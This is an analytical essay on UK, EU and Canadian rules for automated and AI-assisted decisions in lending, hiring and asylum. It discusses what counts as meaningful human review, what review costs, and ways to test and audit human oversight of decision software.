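Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. On 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. In its summary of the Act, the government calls the result "a more permissive framework". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, describes it as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards", quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations*. Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules aren't retroactive. A loan that software refused in January 2026 therefore still falls under the old ones.

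Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Under Article 22C, an organisation that makes a significant decision this way must tell the person about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British lender no longer has to show that it needed to automate. Mills & Reeve note that if it offers these safeguards, it can rely on its own legitimate interests, which an EU lender can't do.

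Asylum is different because Article 22B keeps much of the old ban for decisions that use special category data, which includes a person's ethnicity, religion, political opinions and health. Refugee claims are largely about these things. If software alone refused a woman's claim because it rated her religious conversion as not credible, the Home Office would need either her explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a law that required or authorised the decision. The Home Office might argue that its existing powers to decide claims are enough. A lender that looks only at income and repayments doesn't usually face this restriction.

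Article 22D lets ministers make regulations specifying whether a given kind of decision has meaningful human involvement. Parliament would have to approve them, but a government could in principle declare that a quick signature is enough. Ministers have the same power over decisions by the police and other law enforcement bodies under the *Data Protection Act 2018*. For these bodies, the safeguards cover only adverse decisions, and an agency can skip them for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that a person properly reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable.

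### The ten-second review

The obvious criticism of the EU and British rules is that an organisation can escape them by having someone click "confirm". The applicant could then be worse off than if the organisation had admitted that software made the decision.

Suppose a British lender's software refuses 1,000 people a month. If the lender treats these decisions as automated and 50 people ask for a half-hour review, the reviews take 25 hours. Giving all 1,000 a half-hour review before refusing them would take 500 hours. Applicants get the least protection from the quickest option, in which a clerk spends ten seconds confirming each refusal. This takes less than three hours and lets the lender claim that none of the 1,000 is entitled to a review.

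Regulators answer that the clerk's ten seconds don't count. The EU's data protection authorities said in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from 31 March, is more specific. A reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
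- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria in every person's case, before the decision takes effect. Spot checks don't count as involvement because they leave the other cases unreviewed. Designing the software or entering the data doesn't count either, so the programmers who acquired the discretion once held by Dutch student-grant officers wouldn't qualify. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did.

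If the ICO enforced this, the lender's clerk would fail. But an applicant can't see how long he spent on her file, and a log that only names the reviewer doesn't show it either. She would probably need the regulator or a court to get better evidence, and she has little reason to go to either if the refusal letter says that a member of staff made the decision.

Another weakness is the ICO's definition of a decision. The draft says that software isn't making its own decision when it applies a simple rule chosen by a human, such as a shop accepting only certain payment cards. That is sensible for payment cards, but simple rules did enormous damage in Australia and Michigan. The ICO would probably count a system like Robodebt as making decisions, since the draft includes software that evaluates benefit entitlement through profiling. An agency could still argue that dividing a year's income by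 26 was a rule its managers had chosen.

Courts don't have to follow the ICO's draft guidance. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO said final guidance would follow in the summer. Regulations that came into force on 12 May also require the ICO to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* says that courts will have to take the code into account, but that it probably won't take effect until 2027. The code was still "forthcoming" on 9 November, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

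### Rules that also cover assistance

Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by protecting people whenever software helps with a decision. In American lending, for example, a bank must give a rejected applicant its reasons whether a person or a program turned her down. The EU's directive on platform work also gives workers human review of decisions that automated systems merely support (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026, *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*).

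The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach to uses it classes as high-risk, which include scoring people's creditworthiness and helping authorities examine asylum applications. Article 14 requires suppliers to design such systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell people when the system makes or assists with decisions about them.

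Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, public bodies and lenders that score individuals must assess the risks to people's fundamental rights before they start using a high-risk system. Under Article 86, an applicant who is refused on the basis of such a system's output can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human signed the refusal.

However, the AI part of the Omnibus, which the EU adopted on 29 June 2026, postponed the main duties for these uses to December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from the postponed duties, but it too covers only high-risk systems, so an applicant probably can't use it until the rules that classify those systems take effect.

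Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which dates from 2019, covers technology that assists or replaces the judgement of federal officials. A department must complete and publish an impact assessment, which assigns the system to one of four levels. Software can decide alone at the two lower levels, but at the two higher levels, where harm may be lasting or irreversible, a person must make the final decision and the department must send an explanation with any refusal. The directive isn't limited to AI, so the immigration department's Chinook spreadsheet could still be covered even though the department says it contains no AI.

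| Rule | When it applies | What an applicant can get | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Software alone makes a significant decision | Human intervention, a chance to contest and an explanation | Meaningful human involvement |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Software alone makes a significant decision | Notice, representations, human intervention and a chance to contest | Meaningful human involvement, which ministers can help define |
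| EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 86 | A high-risk system makes or assists with a decision | Notice and an explanation of the system's role | No right to a fresh decision; main duties start in December 2027 |
| Canada's directive | Software makes or assists with a federal decision | An explanation and, at the higher levels, a human final decision | Banks and provincial governments |

The Canadian directive is also a government policy rather than an Act of Parliament. Someone who thinks a department has ignored it would normally have to challenge the refusal itself in court.

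### A refusal written from a summary

Suppose the woman from Kent gets a caseworker who didn't conduct her interview. He reads the AI summary, which leaves out her explanation for changing her account, and signs a refusal without opening the transcript.

The refusal is clearly a significant decision under British law, since the ICO's draft lists a visa refusal among decisions with a legal effect. It is less clear whether the decision was solely automated. The caseworker acted before the refusal took effect and had the authority to grant the claim. He may or may not have been trained in how summaries go wrong. But he ignored the transcript, which contained the important evidence, so on a natural reading he failed to take the relevant data into account.

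The Home Office has a strong argument that the software made no decision. The ICO defines a decision as a conclusion or outcome reached after consideration or analysis. A summary that only condenses an interview contains no conclusion about whether the woman is a refugee. The caseworker reached that conclusion himself, though from poor evidence. A court would probably accept this argument, and Articles 22A to 22D would then not apply to her case, even though the caseworker who refused her never read what she said.

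Her case would be much stronger if the software had labelled her account implausible or recommended refusal, and the caseworker had simply adopted that view. The Home Office would then have to tell her about the automated decision and offer her all four safeguards. The duty would fall on the department, not the company that supplied the model, because the department decides how to use her data. Since her claim involves special category data, she could also argue that the department had no right to automate the decision.

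If a court treats the refusal as a human decision, she still gets written reasons and can appeal, but the reasons needn't mention the summary. If she suspected that the summary existed, she could request a copy of her personal data, which should include it. However, the Home Office can withhold data in an individual case if disclosing it would be likely to prejudice immigration control. She might do better with the public-law argument, made in the legal opinion on the Home Office's tools, that a caseworker must consider the relevant evidence. That duty applies however he used the software.

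In an EU country, her lawyer could cite the SCHUFA ruling, which treats a credit score as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The caseworker relied on the summary more heavily than most banks rely on a score. But a score already evaluates the person, and a neutral summary may not, so it's uncertain whether a court would extend the ruling to summaries. If it did, the asylum authority would need a law that allowed such decisions and protected applicants, and it would have to explain how the software had processed her interview.

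The AI Act should help her more once its main duties apply, because it covers systems that assist with asylum claims. The authority would have to tell her it had used such a system, and she could ask what part it played. She could use the answer in her appeal, though Article 86 wouldn't entitle her to a new interview or a second caseworker.

Even this depends on whether the summarising tool is high-risk. The Act exempts some tools that would otherwise be high-risk, including those that perform only a preparatory task, if they don't materially influence the outcome. The exemption never covers tools that profile people. The supplier could say that its summaries only prepare a caseworker to read the transcript. That may describe the product fairly, but the woman's caseworker used the summary instead of the transcript. Since the supplier classifies the tool before selling it, she could lose the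 right to an explanation because the supplier assumed that caseworkers would read the transcript.

### Employers who thought people were deciding

For its report on hiring, *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It found that many of those using automated recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions", without all the safeguards the law requires.

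The ICO also told employers to apply human involvement consistently to all candidates at each stage. If software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter carefully reads only the top 50 applications, the software alone rejects the other 450, even though the company can truthfully say that a person chooses whom to interview. Similarly, if a lender sends unusual applications to an underwriter and lets software refuse the rest, no person reviews those refusals.

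Candidates often had little chance of noticing. *Transparency and safeguards*, a chapter of the ICO's review, says some of the privacy information employers provided wasn't specific or visible enough.

The ICO didn't give a number for "many" in its main finding, and the employers took part voluntarily, so the review can't show how common the problem is across Britain. Employers who knew they were breaking the law had a reason to stay away. The review was also not an audit, and the ICO qualified its finding with "likely". Still, the finding suggests that organisations can misjudge their own procedures even when they are willing to discuss them with the regulator.

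That makes official figures on automation hard to trust. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that only 1% of British businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, said they made automated decisions in 2024. It says many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers that reported automation is low because people remain involved. The recruitment review suggests it may also be low because some of those people aren't involved enough to count. In a survey cited in the assessment, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, but a recruiter who read only the top 50 applications could truthfully say the same.

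### What a real review costs

A company could reasonably object that a law requiring careful human review makes every decision slower and more expensive. Someone whose boiler has broken in January may prefer a loan decision in two minutes to a more careful one next week. Public bodies have a similar concern. The ICO cites an estimate by the Department for Work and Pensions that algorithms for detecting benefit fraud could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31, but paying staff to examine each flagged claim properly would use up some of that money.

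The impact assessment does little to settle the argument. It estimates that reading the new guidance will cost an organisation £111. If all of the roughly 44,000 businesses thought to use automated decisions read it once, the total would be about £4.9 million. The government expects the new Act to save businesses £4.7 million a year in legal advice, or about £107 per business. These sums are small, but they don't include the reviewers' wages or the applicants' wait. The assessment mentions the cost of keeping records and answering people's requests but gives no figure for either.

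The earlier lending example allows a rough estimate of the cost of human review. If a reviewer costs £25 an hour and spends half an hour on each case, reviewing all 1,000 refusals would cost £12,500 a month, or £12.50 each, while reviewing only the 50 that people challenged would cost £625. A lender that earns £400 on a good loan and loses £4,000 on a bad one could afford to review every refusal, but the expense would be hard to justify for a phone contract worth €10 a month.

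In asylum, the main extra requirement is caseworkers' time. In the Home Office's pilot, caseworkers without AI summaries spent about 72 minutes per case reviewing transcripts. A judge who has to hear the woman's case from the beginning will need much longer, as will the lawyers and interpreter.

The ICO also points out that when an automated decision is wrong, the person affected often bears the loss, not the organisation that made the decision. A bank that wrongly refuses a good borrower loses £400 and never finds out. The borrower may pay far more to borrow elsewhere, but the bank won't count her loss when it calculates whether the review was worth £12.50.

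## How to design a review that can change the outcome

Whether a review is worth £12.50 depends on how often it corrects a wrong decision. Most laws that require human review don't require anyone to measure this. Ben Green, who surveyed such laws in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, proposes requiring governments to test the reviewers as well as the software before using a tool.

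### Evidence before adoption

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress the official's discretion to disagree with the tool. The other seven ask for "meaningful" human input, but none defines the term.

His first objection is that most research suggests people can't reliably do the job these policies give them, and that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. His second is that the promise of a human reviewer makes a bad tool easier to adopt and gives its buyer someone to blame. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm a "second opinion" that a person had to review. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man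 after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would put the burden on the agency, which would have to go through four steps:

1. It explains in writing why the tool suits the decision. The more discretion the decision needs, and the less trustworthy the tool, the smaller the tool's role should be.
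2. If people will work with the tool, it tests them together, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and shows that decisions improve.
3. It publishes the results and gets approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology.
4. It keeps monitoring how staff use the tool, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

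Asylum decisions need a lot of discretion, so under this scheme a caseworker would decide without software unless rigorous research showed that it helped. The Home Office's pilot of interview summaries probably wouldn't have been enough, because specialists removed the faulty summaries before caseworkers saw them.

### What a high bar could hold up

Tests take time, and people go on making bad decisions in the meantime. If a tool would prevent ten wrong refusals a month, delaying it a year for experiments and consultation means 120 more people are wrongly refused. Green's scheme also doesn't require comparable evidence for a change such as the two-hour asylum interview. It seems odd to require more proof for software than for a policy that can do as much damage.

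Green rightly replies in a footnote that agencies that reject an algorithm can still reform in other ways. But his proposal doesn't require them to, and a ministry that can't have its tool may carry on as before. The better reply is that nobody knows in advance whether the tool will prevent ten wrong refusals or cause ten more. A short trial that gives the tool to randomly chosen caseworkers would show which, without delaying a good tool for long.

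His second step is harder to apply to asylum. If an agency can't tell which claimants are refugees, it can't show that a tool improves decisions, so a strict reading would rule out every tool, even useful ones. The Home Office could meet a narrower version by showing that caseworkers who use summaries notice as many of the important facts in a transcript as those who don't. Public approval is also weak protection for claimants who can't vote, because a parliament that wanted fewer refugees might accept a tool biased towards refusal.

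### What the reviewer sees, and when

Two publications from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, cover the practical details. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains why adding a person often fails, and *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns the remedies into questions institutions can ask themselves. Much of the evidence comes from medicine and transport, so an asylum office or a bank would have to test these measures on its own staff.

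One remedy is to have the reviewer record an initial judgment before she sees the machine's output. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. A radiologist who has already recorded her own reading can compare it with a bad suggestion. Green cites experiments in which asking people for an initial judgment improved their use of algorithms, though the Dutch police study suggests that forming one can also make people dismiss good advice.

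The measure suits an underwriter, who can read a loan file before looking at the score. It also suits a caseworker who conducted the interview, because she could spend five minutes listing the facts that matter before opening the summary. A caseworker who inherited the file would have to read the transcript first, which would leave little need for a summary.

Caseworkers could check a summary more quickly if each sentence linked to the transcript passage it came from, and those in the Home Office's pilot missed having such links. Clicking a link reveals an invented or distorted statement, but it can't reveal an omission, because a missing sentence has no link. The software could partly fix this by shading every passage the summary doesn't refer to, so that caseworkers could skim those passages for anything important.

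Most of the cost is in development, but links may also make a summary look more reliable than it is. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians in which wrong treatment recommendations did harm when they came with easily understood explanations. An office should therefore count how often caseworkers click on the links, and how often a link leads to a passage that doesn't support the linked sentence.

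The applicant is best placed to spot an omission. If the woman from Kent could read the summary in her own language, she would notice that it left out why she had changed her account. Suppose that 150 of every 1,000 summaries have a serious fault and caseworkers catch half, leaving 75. If applicants then caught two-thirds of those, only 25 would get through.

This measure costs money for translation and interpreters, and adds perhaps a week to each claim. It would also help people with lawyers more than people without them. A suspicious caseworker might treat a correction as a new story, so the rules would have to require caseworkers to check each correction against the recording, and forbid them from counting it against the claimant if the recording supports it.

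Applicants can also supply relevant information that the algorithm did not have. The Dutch data protection authority consulted on a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025 and published final guidance in July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, not only those the algorithm used. The authority's announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), gives loan applications as an example. A bank could hardly follow this guidance if its online form had no space for an applicant to explain that her income fell because of maternity leave.

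### The price of disagreeing

Reviewers also need to be able to reject an output without pressure from managers or extra paperwork. The EDPS reports that some managers in Poland's job centres, fearing scrutiny from above, discouraged or even prohibited clerks from changing the computer's profiles. Requiring a written reason only for rejections, as the Home Office reportedly does with its IPIC tool, also discourages reviewers from rejecting outputs.

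The obvious fix is to require the same paperwork whether an official accepts or rejects a recommendation. In the earlier example, an official with 40 recommendations spent 50 minutes explaining ten rejections. If she instead spent two minutes on each recommendation, writing her reasons and naming the evidence that mattered most, she would spend 80 minutes however she decided, and agreeing would no longer save her time. The office would pay for an extra half hour of her time a day. Green lists written justification for overrides among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate, so the benefit is plausible but unproven. Staff may also start pasting in the same sentence, which is easy to detect but tedious to police.

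### Finding out whether the review works

According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, Spanish software that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the software's recommendations 95% of the time. We can't tell from that figure whether the officers were thinking for themselves. Blind re-decision, in which a second official decides a random sample of files without seeing the software's output or the first official's decision, could help answer that.

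Suppose two caseworkers working without the tool disagree on 20 of every 100 claims. If blind re-decisions differ from tool-assisted decisions in 30 of every 100, the tool is probably changing outcomes. With 400 claims in each comparison, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The office could then check whether the summaries left something out of the disputed files, though the gap itself wouldn't show who was right. At four hours a file, the two comparisons would take two caseworkers most of a year.

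Planting errors is a cheaper way to test whether reviewers catch mistakes. Airports use software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they missed one. This keeps screeners alert when real weapons are rare and measures how many of the fake ones they catch. An asylum office could do something similar by deleting a crucial sentence from a summary and seeing whether the caseworker notices.

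The earlier formula for whether review helps depends on c, the share of errors that reviewers correct. An office can measure c for summaries by deleting a sentence from some of them and counting how many of these omissions caseworkers find. If they find 60 of 100, they would probably catch between 50% and 70% of similar omissions. The test should also include unaltered summaries, to show how often caseworkers reject good ones.

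The EDPS would plant errors only where this can't harm anyone or make reviewers' work worse. On live claims, the asylum office would have to reveal each planted error before the caseworker signed the decision, and failing to do so even once could leave someone without protection. Closed cases are safer, but caseworkers who know they are taking a test will read more carefully than usual, so the result would overstate how well they normally catch errors.

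Outsiders should be able to see these results. By November 2025, Britain's register of government algorithms listed more than 100 systems. But the ICO notes that the register's entries typically don't report how many cases each system handles, so readers usually can't tell whether a tool affects 50 people or five million. According to Chatham House, there have been calls for a public register of AI used in asylum cases. A useful entry would give the number of summaries produced, the number checked, the number that failed and what counted as a failure, broken down by the claimant's language. Publishing figures that the office already collects would cost very little. It might tempt managers to define failure more narrowly, so the definition has to be public too.

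### Someone outside who can say no

People who check their own office's work may not want to find mistakes. Johann Laux, whose work the EDPS summarises, proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers can be biased or self-interested. He suggests rotating them, having several people share decisions, and letting those affected go to court.

For an appeal to work this way, the judge must be able to start from the evidence. She should have the transcript and recording, along with the summary the caseworker used, so that both sides can show what the summary left out. Providing these documents costs little, but hearings are expensive and come late. Green also points out that when review comes after the decision, people who have already been harmed must ask for it, and many don't know they can.

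An appeal corrects one decision but leaves the tool running. The EDPS checklist therefore includes "stop-the-line" authority, which lets staff halt the entire system if they suspect a general fault, without risking punishment. England's exams regulator had no such power in place in 2020, when it used an algorithm to standardise grades and about 40% of students got lower results than their teachers had predicted. Its external advisory group couldn't change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

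It helps to agree beforehand on what result would suspend the tool. Say an office checks 50 random summaries a week and suspends the tool if six or more have serious faults. If 5% of all summaries had serious faults, this rule would suspend the tool by chance about one week in 26. If 20% did, it would suspend the tool in about 19 weeks out of 20. A lower threshold would stop bad tools sooner but interrupt good ones more often.

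An office can realistically suspend the tool only if it can manage without it. The tool saved 23 minutes a case in the pilot, so an office with 1,000 cases a week would need about 383 more hours of work each week without it, or ten extra caseworkers. If managers have already used the time saved to raise targets or cut staff, people will be reluctant to suspend the tool.

### Nine reviewers, or twenty-three

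If an office handles 1,000 cases a week, reviewing all of them at 20 minutes each takes about 333 hours. That requires nine full-time reviewers working 37 hours a week, if they spend all their time on reviews. If holidays, illness and meetings take up a fifth of their time, the office needs more than eleven.

Twenty minutes may be plenty for a loan file, but an asylum interview transcript can run to 50 pages, which leaves 24 seconds a page. At that pace, a reviewer would read about 22 accounts of persecution a day. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift and "cool-down" periods after emotionally demanding decisions, both of which would further increase the number of reviewers needed.

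At a more reasonable pace of one minute per page, checking a summary against the transcript takes 50 minutes. The table compares this with the 383 hours the summaries would save if the pilot's figure held.

| What the office checks each week | Time per case | Total hours | Reviewers | Effect on the 383 hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 cases, quickly | 20 minutes | 333 | 9 | 50 hours left |
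| All 1,000 against the full transcript | 50 minutes | 833 | 23 | 450 hours lost |
| 500 refusals against the full transcript | 50 minutes | 417 | 11 | 33 hours lost |
| A random 100 against the full transcript | 50 minutes | 83 | 2 | 300 hours left |

So even if half of all claims ended in refusal and the office checked only those, it would lose time by using the tool. A caseworker who does the checking herself has the same problem, since spending an extra 23 minutes on the transcript cancels out the time the tool saves her.

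Sampling preserves most of the saving, but it leaves 900 summaries unchecked. The EDPS warns that sampling often finds a mistake only after the decision has taken effect, and that it can miss faults that mainly affect a small group. The EDPS suggests checking more of the risky or uncertain cases. For example, an asylum office could check every summary of an interview about sexual violence and a smaller share of the rest.

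These figures suggest that having claimants check their own summaries would be an efficient use of staff time. If staff needed ten minutes to send each summary and record any corrections, covering all 1,000 cases would take 167 hours a week. Some of the time saved would come from moving work onto claimants, interpreters and lawyers, so the government should pay for their time too, although claimants wouldn't have to read 50 pages to find out what they said.

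### Tools that no reviewer could fix

The EDPS says that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm shouldn't go into use until its designers have fixed it. It would reject some systems altogether, such as emotion recognition in recruitment. The same reasoning applies to software that is supposed to tell from a claimant's face whether she is lying. If it rates her 40% credible, the caseworker has no way to check that number. He can only follow it or ignore it and decide as he would have without it. The EU's AI Act bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, but it classes lie detectors used by migration authorities as high-risk instead of banning them.

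Green defends "red lines" for a different reason. Critics of police facial recognition and predictive policing say that these tools expand surveillance and entrench inequality, and would do so even if they made no mistakes. Groups including Amnesty International and European Digital Rights have called for bans on facial recognition, and several American cities have stopped their police from using it. Green adds that better human review would make such tools harder to oppose, because opponents could no longer object to errors. Someone who thinks accurate facial recognition is a fair way to catch murderers will disagree, and no experiment with reviewers could settle that disagreement.

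Whether a reviewer can compare a tool's output with something independent of it seems to matter more than whether anyone can follow how the tool works. A second interpreter can check a machine translation without knowing how the model produced it, but a reviewer can check a credibility score only against the claimant's account, which she already had to judge. Chatham House's suggestion of a ban or moratorium on tools whose workings nobody can follow, at least until methods for explaining them improve, therefore seems to use the wrong criterion.
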